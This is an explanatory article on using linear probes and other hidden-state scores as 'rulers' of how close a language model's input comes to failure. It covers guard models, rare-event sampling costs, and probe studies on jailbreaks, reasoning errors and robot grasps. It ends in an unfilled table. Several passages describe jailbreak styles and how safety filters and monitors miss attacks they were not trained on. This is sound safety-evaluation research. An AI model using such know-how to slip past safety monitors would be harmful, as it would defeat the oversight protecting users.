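# Linear probes as measures of how close an input is to failure

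## Hidden states, linear probes and rare failures

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input. Researchers fit it on labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and then use it to sort new inputs into the two groups. The probe bases each yes-or-no output on a numerical score, which can also be used to measure how close an input comes to making the system fail. A score used this way is a *ruler*, a function that turns a network's internal state into one number, where a larger number means closer to failure.

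Researchers are interested in measuring how close an input is to failure because safety-trained language models rarely fail, and counting rare failures takes many trials. Inputs that come close to failure are much more common, so a reliable measure of closeness would give evaluators far more data.

### Hidden states

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes one list of numbers per token. This list is called a hidden state, though many papers call it an activation or an embedding. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks from inside a model, uses the common notation h_t^(ℓ) for the hidden state at token position t and layer ℓ, which is a vector of d real numbers. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, d is 4,096.

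A vector of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers describe vectors in terms of distances, directions and regions. To get one point for a whole text rather than one per token, they usually take the hidden state at the last token or average the hidden states of all tokens.

### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates:

s(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

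The weights w and the constant b are fitted to labelled examples. The probe outputs "harmful" if s(h) exceeds a cut-off and "harmless" otherwise. Geometrically, the weights define a direction, and the cut-off defines a flat boundary perpendicular to it. On the harmful side, the score increases with distance from the boundary.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They fitted a separate probe at each layer without changing the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. On ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block listed. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the pixels do, but they change its form, much as a lion is easier to recognize in a photograph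 than in a printout of the file's bytes. A probe measures how much of the information a weighted sum can extract.

The procedure is much the same for language models. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in code, describes the usual arrangement of one probe after each layer, fitted on a dataset built around a single property, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. For safety, the property is harmfulness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a design for safeguards in production systems, applies linear probes to a model's output while the model is still generating it, and averages the scores over consecutive tokens so that a harmless text isn't flagged because of one unusual activation.

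*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) fitted probes to the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and reports F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 100% is perfect) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. The paper concludes that safety information is linearly separable in the hidden states. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a single weighted sum over 4,096 numbers has 4,097, so the scores are better evidence that the information is present than that one direction captures it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) draws more cautious conclusions about what probes detect. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sound harmful.

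### Principal-component analysis

Principal-component analysis also yields a direction, but needs no labels. It subtracts the average, h̄, from each of a few thousand hidden states h, then finds the unit vector v along which the resulting points spread out most, meaning the one that maximizes the variance of v·(h − h̄). This vector is the first principal component, PC1, and it is the eigenvector of the points' covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue. If the points form a cigar-shaped cloud, PC1 runs along its length, and a point's position on that axis preserves most of what distinguishes it from the others.

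PC1 roughly follows the largest difference among the texts, whether or not that difference relates to safety. In a collection that mixes successful and failed attacks, it may be whether the attack succeeded, but it may also be the text's length or language. The sign of PC1 is also arbitrary, since v and −v have the same variance, so somebody has to check which end holds the failures before using position along PC1 to measure how close an input is to failure.

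### Failures as directions

The idea that a model's mistakes might lie along a direction was applied to image classifiers before it was used in language-model safety. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear support vector machine for each class to predict which held-out images the image classifier would get wrong. A linear support vector machine separates two groups with a flat boundary, and the signed distance from that boundary ranked the images from easy to hard.

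One test used a model trained to tell old faces from young ones on data in which most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors. The ranking succeeded by relying on gender, which correlated with error in that dataset. There is little reason to expect the same direction to find errors in a dataset without that skew.

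In that study, Jain and colleagues took the vectors from CLIP, a separate network that maps images and text into one shared space, rather than from the failing model. They did this because a classifier that has memorised its training images may place similar test images far away from them. Researchers have to choose which model's hidden states to use, and those working on language models often choose a separate guard model's.

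### Guard models and jailbreaks

A guard model is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned Llama2-7b for this task on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model takes a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and generates either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. It can assess the user's message or the assistant's reply, which are different tasks because a dangerous request may get a safe refusal.

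Since the verdict is the first output token, the probability the model assigns to it can serve as a score between 0 and 1. The model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, a later version built on Llama-3.1-8B, recommends using this score and applying a threshold when a user needs a binary decision. Other companies publish similar models; NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* covers 23 categories of unsafe content in nine languages.

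Meta reports a false-positive rate of 4.0% for the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B on its internal English test of responses. That rate is good for a content filter but far too high for counting very rare events with the guard alone. If it held on ordinary traffic, there would be about 4,000 false alarms for every true failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses. The rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower, since safety test sets tend to include borderline cases. Meta also warns in the model card that adversarial inputs may get past the guard.

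A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce something it should refuse. Researchers have automated the search for jailbreaks in several ways, two of which produce very different text. PAIR-style attacks reword a request conversationally and look like ordinary, if somewhat elaborate, prose. GCG-style attacks append a string of characters to the request, often one that no person would write. Hidden states from one style may therefore differ considerably from those used to fit a probe on the other.

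### What it costs to count a rare failure

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes rare events in these systems as behaviour that is far from typical but highly significant. The most obvious reason they matter is the scale of use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at which a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. The Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that events that hardly ever occur in testing can become common in deployment, because attackers choose their inputs or because the model behaves differently when conditions change.

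The obvious way to estimate such a probability is to draw N inputs at random, run the model on each and divide the number of failures by N. Statisticians call this direct or plain Monte Carlo. It is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average, and Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, works out how far a single estimate typically strays. Each sample either fails, with probability p, or does not, so the estimate has variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

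√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) for small p

The product Np is the expected number of failures in the sample. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 observed failures, however rare failures are. At p = 10⁻⁵, that takes about 10⁷ samples. Liu and colleagues put the requirement at that probability on the order of 10⁶ samples, which would yield around ten failures and a less precise estimate, with a relative error of roughly 32%.

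Small budgets run into a further difficulty, which is that the estimate is often exactly zero. ARC compared estimation methods on small language models for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method the equivalent of about 65,000 runs of the model. The formula and that budget together give the following figures for plain sampling:

| Failure probability | Samples for 10% relative error | Chance of seeing no failure in 65,536 samples |
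| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁷ | 52% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁹ | 99.3% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 99.99% |

An estimate of zero does not show whether failure is impossible or just too rare to appear in the sample. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that even sampling methods that search input texts for triggers often find none for the rarest targets, so they also return zero.

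Plain sampling has the advantage that its error does not depend on how many dimensions the input has or on any assumption about where the failures lie. Zuev remarks that engineers therefore still use it to check faster methods, even where it is too slow for routine use.

### Why a graded score could help

Zuev's examples come from structural engineering, where the same problem arose decades earlier. Suppose an engineer simulates a building under 1,000 random loads, where failure means that the roof moves further than some limit, and none of the simulations fails. If the engineer knows only that every run was safe, they can conclude little more than that failure is probably rarer than a few in a thousand. But the simulation also records how far the roof moved each time, so the engineer can rank the runs by how close they came to the limit and concentrate further simulations around the closest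 ones. These near-failures are plentiful and give information about where the failures are.

Yes-or-no labels on a language model's outputs can't rank inputs by how close they are to failure. Every refusal gets the same label, even if the model nearly complied. *Safety Beyond the Interface* acknowledges this limitation for its own probes, which predict binary labels, while real deployments may need finer-grained risk scores. A score computed from hidden states would provide a useful ranking if it tracked how close each input is to failure.

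That condition is harder to meet for a language model than for the building. The engineer defined failure as too much roof displacement, so displacement measures closeness to failure by definition. No definition links a weighted sum of 4,096 activations to a jailbreak, so the link has to be established from data. How much this link matters depends on how the hidden states are used. Liu and colleagues use them only to decide which half-finished responses should get more of the sampling budget, and they prove that their estimate stays unbiased whatever signal they use for this, so a poor signal only wastes computation.

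*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a preprint posted in June and revised in November, introduced the term "geometric rulers". Its method aims to estimate the probability of rare failures by counting how often a ruler exceeds a threshold and then correcting the count. Wang, Dong and colleagues tried it first on an image classifier for handwritten digits and then on jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the jailbreaks, they used Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge and built the ruler from that model's hidden states.

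The target jailbreak probability is a rate over all users' queries, and attackers send only a small share of them. If one query in a thousand is an attack and between 5% and 25% of attacks succeed, the overall rate is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Wang and colleagues estimate that measuring such a rate to within 10% by plain sampling takes 10⁶ to 10⁷ samples. The formula gives a somewhat lower range, from 400,000 to 2 million. Each sample requires a query to the model and a verdict from the judge.

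## What it means for an input to be close to failure

A ruler gives larger numbers to inputs that are closer to failure, so building one requires defining failure and closeness. The *failure region* is the set of inputs for which a system does what it must not do, or the set of hidden states those inputs produce. This definition is enough for an image classifier because the same image always gets the same answer, so each image is either inside the region or outside it.

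Language models usually sample their output, so the same prompt can lead to a failure on one attempt and a refusal on the next. Liu and colleagues get around this by defining failure on complete responses. An evaluator gives each response x a score R(x), and the failure region is the set of responses whose score reaches a fixed level γ*:

A* = {x : R(x) ≥ γ*}

The region then depends on the model, the evaluator, and the chosen level. If a developer revises its definition of harmful content, responses can enter the region even if the model stays the same.

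"Close" can mean that a hidden state is near the edge of the failure region, that the current state is likely to lead to failure eventually, or that failure is soon. An input that is close in one sense is often close in the others, but not always. A response may be almost certain to turn harmful, but not for several hundred tokens. A robot about to grip a cup may be a fraction of a second from the outcome, with success and failure both still possible.

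### Distance to a boundary

Distance is the easiest of these to compute. If a linear probe has the score s(h) = w·h + b and its boundary lies where the score is zero, the distance from a hidden state h to the boundary is

|s(h)| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With weights (3, 4) and b = −5, the hidden state (3, 4) scores 20 and lies 4 units from the boundary. Doubling the weights and the constant doubles every score but leaves the boundary and all distances where they were, so a raw score is not yet a distance.

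The formula gives the distance to the probe's boundary, which may not match the edge of the true failure region. The probe's accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary the labelled examples fall, and many boundaries can classify the same examples equally well.

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured how much similarly accurate models differ in how close their inputs are to failure. They froze pretrained networks, trained a linear classifier on each network's hidden states, then nudged each hidden state towards the classifier's second-ranked label until the predicted label changed or the search reached its step limit. On handwritten digits, two networks whose accuracy differed by about one percentage point differed by 65 points in the share of hidden states whose label flipped. On film reviews, two networks with the same accuracy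 to two decimal places differed by 19 points in that share.

Those comparisons change the network along with the boundary. The search also used the same radius for every network on a given dataset. That radius may be large in one network's space and small in another's, which could explain part of the gap. In a cleaner test, Gemou and colleagues kept the hidden states fixed and retrained only the linear classifier, with different starting weights and different penalties on large weights. They report that this also changed which labels could be flipped, while accuracy stayed about the same. Two probes can therefore assign the same label to almost every input but place different inputs near the boundary.

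Distance to the boundary can also mislead because the shortest path across it may end in a region with few real examples of the new class, as it did for some of the flipped hidden states. Gemou and colleagues measure this with *local support*, the distance from a hidden state to its 20th-nearest example of the target class. They find that it helps predict which labels can be flipped, even after accounting for distance to the boundary. In a language model, a hidden state could be very close to a probe's boundary in a direction that no actual text would move it, in which case the input would not be close to failure in practice.

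### Probability of failing from the current state

The second meaning of closeness is about what the model is likely to do next. Liu and colleagues define it exactly for a partly written response. Let x₁:ₜ be the prefix, meaning the first t tokens of the response. The *prefix value function* is

ψ*ₜ(x₁:ₜ) = P(A* | X₁:ₜ = x₁:ₜ)

Closeness to failure is the probability that a response ends in the failure region when the model completes it from a given prefix. To estimate it, a researcher could have the model complete the same prefix 1,000 times. If 30 of the responses fail, the probability is about 0.03.

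Before the first token, the prefix is empty and the value is the failure probability for the prompt as a whole, which Liu and colleagues want to estimate. After the last token, the value is either 0 or 1. In between, the value at each token is the average of the possible values at the next token, weighted by how likely the model is to generate each next token. The expected change at each step is therefore zero, although a single token can change the value a lot.

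The probability that a prefix leads to failure would be the ideal measure of how close it is to failure. A prefix with a value of 0.04 is exactly twice as likely to end in failure as one with 0.02, even if their topics and prompts differ. Two prefixes with the same value are also interchangeable for estimating the overall failure probability, however different their wording. Liu and colleagues propose weighted ensemble sampling, which sorts half-finished responses into groups with similar prospects, and they say that the grouping would ideally follow this probability.

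The ideal measure is impractical to compute. When its value is small, estimating it takes as many samples as estimating any other small probability, so we would have to solve the original problem again at every token.

Liu and colleagues point out that a substitute for the value only has to separate prefixes with different prospects, not estimate the value itself. On an unfinished response, the evaluator's score R mostly measures how harmful the text already is, so it can miss these differences. For example, two children's stories can open with the same harmless sentence, and so get the same low score, but have very different chances of turning toxic by the end. Liu and colleagues therefore group early prefixes by their hidden states and switch to the evaluator's score once there is more text to evaluate.

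### An ordering without a unit

*SCARCE* estimates failure probabilities for whole inputs, and its rulers have to meet much weaker conditions than the prefix value function does. Wang and colleagues set two requirements:

- Failures must become more concentrated as the threshold rises. Among inputs that score above τ, the share that fail should grow as τ grows.
- The score must come from labelled samples, and researchers must build it offline, before they start estimating.

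They describe the resulting rulers as replacements for the handcrafted performance functions of traditional methods, such as the roof displacement of a building.

The first requirement concerns only the order in which a ruler puts inputs. If a ruler s meets it, so does s³, because cubing the scores doesn't change their order. Two inputs that scored 2 and 4 now score 8 and 64, and neither pair of numbers is more correct. An input that scores 4 therefore need not be twice as close to failure as one that scores 2, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be the same size as the step from 5 to 6. Similarly, diamond scores 10 on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness and corundum scores 9, but diamond is several times harder.

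The requirement does not guarantee that the scores order individual inputs correctly. For example, three equally large groups of inputs could score 1, 2 and 3 and fail 5%, 3% and 20% of the time, respectively. Failures would then make up 9.3% of all inputs, 11.5% of those scoring at least 2, and 20% of those scoring 3. They become more concentrated at each step, as required, even though inputs scoring 2 fail less often than inputs scoring 1. This does not affect a method that only counts how many inputs exceed a threshold, but it would mislead someone who used the scores to decide which of two prompts to investigate first.

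### Probes trained on yes-or-no labels

Yes-or-no labels don't record how close an input came to failure, so a probe trained on them may not measure closeness.

There is good theoretical reason to expect that a linear probe might measure how close an input is to failure. Training a probe with a standard loss function, such as the one used in logistic regression, pushes its output towards the probability of the label given the hidden state. If each label records how one sampled response turned out, that probability is closely related to the prefix value function, which gives the true chance of success from each point in the response. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible probe of this kind recovers this function, provided that the hidden states keep all the relevant information in the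 prefix.

The argument doesn't apply to labels that are fixed properties of a text, such as whether a request is harmful. Such a label involves no chance, so a perfect probe would output only 0 or 1. Intermediate scores from a real probe reflect what the probe failed to learn, which may be unrelated to how likely the model is to comply.

Subhnil and colleagues tested the more favourable case, where labels record sampled outcomes. The failures in their study are wrong answers to hard mathematics problems, so the results may not hold for jailbreaks. But unlike most work on safety probing, the study directly estimates the probability of failure from many points along each response.

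Researchers collected 144,000 written attempts from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on a set of 35,854 problems. They divided every attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. For each wrong attempt, they had the model continue 8 or 16 times from the start and from each of roughly every second step, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. That frequency estimates Vₜ, the probability of success from step t. If failure means a wrong answer, the prefix value function is 1 − Vₜ.

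The definitions of the failure types use the best chance still to come in an attempt:

V*ₜ = the highest value of V at step t or at any later step

An attempt is a *capability gap* if V* is at or below 0.1 from the start, meaning the model was always unlikely to solve the problem. It is a *near miss* if V* stays above 0.1 at every step, even though the answer is wrong. The paper calls the remaining attempts *PITs*. In these, V* starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below partway through, typically because the model makes a mistake and doesn't recover.

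The main probe in the study, called the confidence probe, is a small transformer with 17 million parameters at the 8B scale, so it is considerably more flexible than a linear probe. Subhnil and colleagues trained it to predict from hidden states whether an attempt's final answer was correct. They counted a wrong attempt as missed if, at the final step, the probe still gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. For the 8B model, the results were as follows:

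| Type of wrong attempt | Share of wrong attempts | Missed by the confidence probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gap | 53% | 79.7% |
| PIT | 38% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 9% | 46.6% |

A measure of closeness to failure should rank near misses as the least hopeless of the three, because the model still had a real chance of success at the last point tested, but the confidence probe ranked them as the most hopeless. The probability that it gives a random PIT a higher predicted chance of being correct than a random near miss (the AUROC) is 0.76, where 0.5 would mean it separates the two groups no better than chance.

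The probe separated right from wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.81, and its predicted probabilities matched the actual success rates well over the whole set. But only about 17% of the 8B model's attempts were wrong, so a probe could be right on average and still order the failures badly. Differences in length, difficulty, answer position and initial chance of success don't explain the result at 8B, where a gap of 12.5 percentage points between the miss rates of PITs and near misses remained after controlling for them. At 4B the remaining gap was 3.7 points, less than the 8 points that the researchers had decided in advance to count as an effect.

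They then trained another probe on the same hidden states, replacing the yes-or-no label for wrong attempts with the measured success rate of the continuations. The ordering reversed, with the probability that a PIT scored higher than a near miss falling from 0.76 to 0.40 at 8B and from 0.67 to 0.36 at 4B.

The experiment can't establish that yes-or-no labels were the problem, because the two probes also differed in which steps they could attend to, how they weighted the steps and how long they trained. Near misses are defined by a success rate above 10% at the last tested step, so a probe trained on success rates learns to predict something very close to the quantity that defines them. A fault in how the researchers stored positions also meant that for about half of the attempts the "final" hidden state came from an earlier step. The comparison does establish that either ordering can be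 read out of the same hidden states, and that a good score on right-versus-wrong classification doesn't show which one a probe has learned.

Training on success rates didn't give the probe's scores a unit either. A related probe, trained only on attempts that had been recoverable at the start, separated near misses from PITs with an AUROC of 0.91. But on the 8B model, its estimates of the success rate at each step were off by 0.126 on average, which is worse than the 0.109 from predicting zero everywhere.

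A measure of closeness to failure like those in *SCARCE* has to pick out the inputs that nearly failed, so its most important comparisons are among inputs that did not fail. Subhnil and colleagues compared types of failure, so they did not test these comparisons directly. Still, their result removes the main reason to trust such comparisons without testing them. If a probe trained on outcomes can rank failures in the wrong order, it could also misrank successes, and yes-or-no labels would not reveal the error.

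### Time until failure

Closeness in time is the number of steps left before the failure. In a similar task, Subhnil and colleagues tried to locate the step at which a PIT becomes unrecoverable. At 4B, a probe trained on that task came within two steps of the correct one 46.3% of the time. Always choosing the step a fixed fraction of the way through the attempt, without using the hidden states, did so 46.9% of the time. Failures in long processes tend to come late, so any score that rises over time will look like an early warning.

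Robots are a better setting for studying time to failure because a dropped object or a missed grasp happens at a definite moment. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. They tested it on five simulated tasks, with 100 episodes per condition. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the model's success rate from 57% to 17%.

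One evaluation tested linear probes fitted to a robot control model's internal activations to pick out steps shortly before a failure. It counted a step as close to failure if it fell within the last 15 steps before the failure time. Within failed episodes, the best probe ranked these steps above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method, which measured how much the robot's actions changed when the image changed slightly, scored 0.496, which is no better than chance.

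Mahato and Ren worry that the probe may detect the altered scenery instead of the coming failure. The rectangle was in every image of the episodes they ranked, so its presence alone can't explain how the probe distinguished late steps from early ones. When they applied the probe without refitting to episodes with a shaken camera image, the AUROC dropped to 0.689. That is above chance, which suggests the probe isn't responding only to the rectangle, but it may still be responding to general image quality or progress through the task.

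Progress through the task seems a particularly plausible explanation. When none of the automatic checks for mistakes had fired, the researchers took the end of the episode as the failure time, so in those episodes a simple clock would also predict failure very well. The fitting and test episodes also began from identical simulated scenes, which helped the probe further.

The probe would also have been hard to use as an alarm. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of steps in undisturbed episodes would exceed it, and the probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed episode. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 such episodes even with a clear view, but those failures can hardly account for more than three warnings per episode.

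Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, define the failure time as the earliest moment when the responsible mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would step in. They give a detector credit only for alarms raised by then. Many earlier detectors were trained on every step of a failed episode, including the steps after the mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that this teaches a probe to recognize scenes where the failure has already happened, such as a cup lying on its side, so they trained theirs only on the steps before the mistake. They report that including the later steps in training made early detection worse on their largest benchmark. Their probe is a recurrent network with 6.6 million parameters, not a linear probe.

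The measure is the average share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. An alarm unrelated to the outcome would score about 20%. The probe scored 67.8% on tasks from the training set. On tasks that required a type of skill absent from training, it scored 39.0%, compared with 30.1% for the strongest earlier learned detector. With a physical robot, the score fell from 47.6% on familiar tasks to 25.8% on new ones. Much of what the probe had learned about approaching failure was evidently specific to its training tasks.

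Another way to deal with time is to hold it constant. The monitor in *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) always runs a fixed number of steps before a robot's gripper is due to close, so the time remaining can't distinguish good grasps from bad ones. Given the robot's planned actions, a separate network predicts what the hidden state will be just after the gripper closes, and a linear probe converts that predicted state into a probability of failure. The score therefore measures closeness to failure as a probability, at a fixed time before the gripper is due to close.

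On 50 live attempts at each of four grasping tasks, the probe had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.966, while a probe on the current hidden state had AUROCs between 0.829 and 0.862. The difference was large for cups, boxes and pencils, but for towels the scores were 0.904 and 0.862, a difference too small to mean much with 50 attempts. Even with the best ranking, choosing a threshold involved a trade-off. On boxes, Zheng and colleagues caught every failed grasp but also flagged a quarter of the successful ones.

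## How a direction in hidden-state space gives a score

It takes only a few steps to turn a text into a score. A researcher chooses a text, runs it through a model, takes the hidden states from one layer and combines them into a single vector z. Most rulers then subtract a fixed reference point o and take a weighted sum using a direction d:

G(z) = (z − o)·d

If d has length 1, the score is the distance from o to z measured along d. Movement at right angles to d doesn't change the score, so two texts can have very different hidden states and still get the same score.

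The reference point is usually an average of hidden states, so a typical text scores near zero. Moving this point adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the ranking of texts. Researchers also commonly divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which can change the ranking because it changes how much each coordinate influences the direction they compute.

### Choosing the text, layer and tokens

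The text can be a prompt, a response or a whole conversation. Researchers usually wrap it in the model's chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so the model processes it as it would in normal use.

The last layer is a convenient choice because the model computes its output from that layer. But Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, found that earlier layers can hold safety information that barely reaches the output. They studied records of AI agents using software tools and selected pairs with identical messages and final actions. The records in each pair differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which lacked some information in the unsafe version.

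The outputs of three guard models ranked the unsafe record above the safe one no more often than chance. Jiao and Anderson then averaged the hidden states of the safe and unsafe records separately and used the difference between the averages as a direction. In the same models, this direction ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly. Accuracy peaked in the intermediate layers and declined towards the last one. The 94% is a maximum over layers and models, so it somewhat overstates typical accuracy. As a control, they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. Accuracy fell to near chance, so the direction was not just detecting incomplete descriptions.

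The next choice is which tokens to use. The hidden state at the last token can contain information from all earlier tokens, but the model also uses it to predict the next token, so it may mostly reflect how the model is about to reply. Averaging over all tokens avoids relying on one position but weakens the signal from a short passage. For example, a 20-token harmful sentence in a 500-token response has 4% of the weight in the average.

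The token position also affects what a score means. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) measures the difference between harmful and benign prompts twice, once over the tokens of the request and once over the template tokens just before the response. It describes a pattern in which the difference stays strong at the request but weakens just before the response, so a score based on the template tokens would reflect the harmful request much less than one based on the request tokens.

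*HSF* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that blocks jailbreaks before the model responds. The filter is a small classifier trained on the hidden states of the last k tokens, joined end to end. Its AUROC on ordinary test data was at least 0.998 for every k from 1 to 8. On Llama-2-7B-chat, though, a jailbreak method called DeepInception succeeded 60% of the time with k = 6, 0% with k = 7 and 66% with k = 8. The paper reports a 44% success rate with no filter, and a filter that only blocks prompts shouldn't raise that rate, so the two sets of figures are probably not comparable. Even so, the swings suggest that including one more token can greatly change how well the classifier blocks attacks it wasn't trained on.

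### Directions from labelled averages

The remaining choice is the direction. Wang and colleagues list seven families of rulers, two of which don't use a direction. A two-dimensional example shows how the families differ.

Suppose each hidden state has only two coordinates, one horizontal and one vertical. Harmless texts form a cloud centred on (0, 0), and failures form a cloud of the same shape centred on (2, 0). Within each cloud, the variance is 0.25 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Only the horizontal coordinate helps tell failures from harmless texts. The vertical one might reflect something irrelevant, such as text length.

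The simplest ruler is the **mean difference**, which Wang and colleagues call the centroid direction. With μ_b for the average hidden state of the failures and μ_g for the average of the harmless texts, the direction is

d = (μ_b − μ_g) / ‖μ_b − μ_g‖

The direction points from the typical harmless text to the typical failure, and a text's score is how far along that line it lies. In the example, the direction is (1, 0). If the score is measured from the harmless mean, a text at (1.5, 3) scores 1.5.

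The **rotated centroid** starts from the same direction and turns it by an angle θ, in case a nearby direction works better. The rotation takes place in the plane of the first two principal components, a and b. Writing the original direction as αa + βb + d_⊥, where d_⊥ is the part outside that plane, the new direction is

d_θ = (α cos θ − β sin θ)a + (α sin θ + β cos θ)b + d_⊥

Rotating the direction by 30° in the example gives (0.87, 0.5), which mixes some of the irrelevant vertical coordinate into the score. Rotating it by 90° gives (0, 1), which discards the difference between the averages. In more dimensions, a 90° rotation still keeps d_⊥, the part of the original direction outside the plane of rotation, so it discards more when more of that direction lies in the plane. This may help explain how the 90° version could be the most accurate ruler on handwritten digits and the least accurate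 on jailbreaks.

**Fisher's linear discriminant** also starts from the two averages, but it takes account of how the points vary within each class:

w = (S_w + λI)⁻¹(μ_b − μ_g)

Here S_w is the within-class covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot get less weight, because a difference along them is weak evidence of a text's class.

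In the example, Fisher's discriminant has the same direction as the mean difference. The directions differ if the clouds are tilted. Suppose that within each class, the horizontal coordinate x and the vertical coordinate y have a covariance of 0.2, so texts with a higher y also tend to lie further right. The mean difference still gives the score x, while Fisher's discriminant, ignoring λ, gives a multiple of x − 0.4y. Subtracting 0.4y removes the part of x that y predicts, which increases the gap between the class averages from 4 within-class standard deviations to about 4.9.

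**Logistic regression** fits the weights w and the constant b directly, so that the score w·z + b predicts the labels as well as possible. Wang and colleagues add a penalty on large weights. If the clouds in the example are normally distributed and there is no penalty, the best possible score with equal numbers of harmless texts and failures is 8x − 8. This score is the log odds of failure, so a text at x = 1 has a 50% chance of being a failure. With 1% failures, the best score is about 8x − 12.6, which moves the 50% point to about x = 1.57. Making failures rarer changes the constant but not the direction.

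### PC1 depends on the mix of texts

The score for PC1, the direction along which the hidden states vary most, is

G(z) = (z − z̄)·v₁

where z̄ is the average of all the hidden states and v₁ is the first principal component. The researcher chooses the sign so that failures tend to score higher.

Whether PC1 finds the failures in the example depends on how common they are. Let π be the share of failures in the corpus. Horizontal variance comes partly from the spread within each cloud and partly from the distance of 2 between the clouds:

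horizontal variance = 0.25 + 4π(1 − π)

The vertical variance is always 0.5, because both clouds are centred at the same height. With equal numbers of failures and harmless texts, the horizontal variance is 1.25, so PC1 is horizontal and separates the classes well. With 1% failures, the horizontal variance is about 0.29, which is less than 0.5, so PC1 is vertical and failures get the same range of scores as harmless texts. PC1 switches direction at about 6.7% failures. The switch is sudden only because the clouds line up with the axes, and PC1 would turn gradually if they were tilted.

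The 6.7% is specific to the invented numbers, but PC1 generally depends on the mix of texts. A difference between two groups contributes little to the total variance if one group is tiny. If one response in 10,000 is a jailbreak, PC1 fitted on ordinary traffic will almost certainly reflect something else, such as topic or language. To find failures with PC1, a researcher needs a corpus in which failures are common. Building one takes some knowledge of which texts are likely to be failures, even if nobody labels each one.

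### Rulers that measure distance from the failures

The other two rulers measure how similar a hidden state is to known failures. The **Mahalanobis distance** is a distance to the average failure that allows for the shape of the cloud:

G(z) = −√((z − μ_b)ᵀ Σ_b⁻¹ (z − μ_b))

Σ_b is the covariance matrix of the failures. The formula gives more weight to a displacement in directions where the failures vary little, much as a height 10 cm from the average is more unusual in a group of people of similar height. Because of the minus sign, a larger score means the input is closer to failure, and the highest possible score is zero, at the average failure.

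The Mahalanobis score has no preferred direction, so it is low on every side of the failure cloud. In the example, the harmless mean at (0, 0) scores −4, and so does a point at (4, 0), which lies further from the harmless texts than the average failure does. If hidden states further right come from more extreme versions of the same failure, their low scores wrongly mark them as safe.

A **one-class support vector machine** replaces the single average with a boundary around the examples:

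G(z) = Σᵢ αᵢK(z, zᵢ) − ρ

K measures the similarity between z and a known failure zᵢ, the weights αᵢ set how much each failure counts, and ρ sets the boundary at a score of zero. With the commonly used Gaussian kernel for K, the score is high near the known failures and falls with distance from them. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this score can fit a failure region that is curved or in several pieces.

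Wang and colleagues built three versions of each of these rulers. One measures closeness to the failures, another measures distance from the harmless texts, and the third combines the two. The table uses the failure-based versions to score three points in the two-dimensional example. It takes the harmless mean as the reference point for the two centroid rulers and assumes normal clouds and no penalties. The classes are equally common in every row except the second PC1 row.

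| Ruler | Labels used to build the score | Harmless mean (0, 0) | Failure mean (2, 0) | Beyond the failures (4, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
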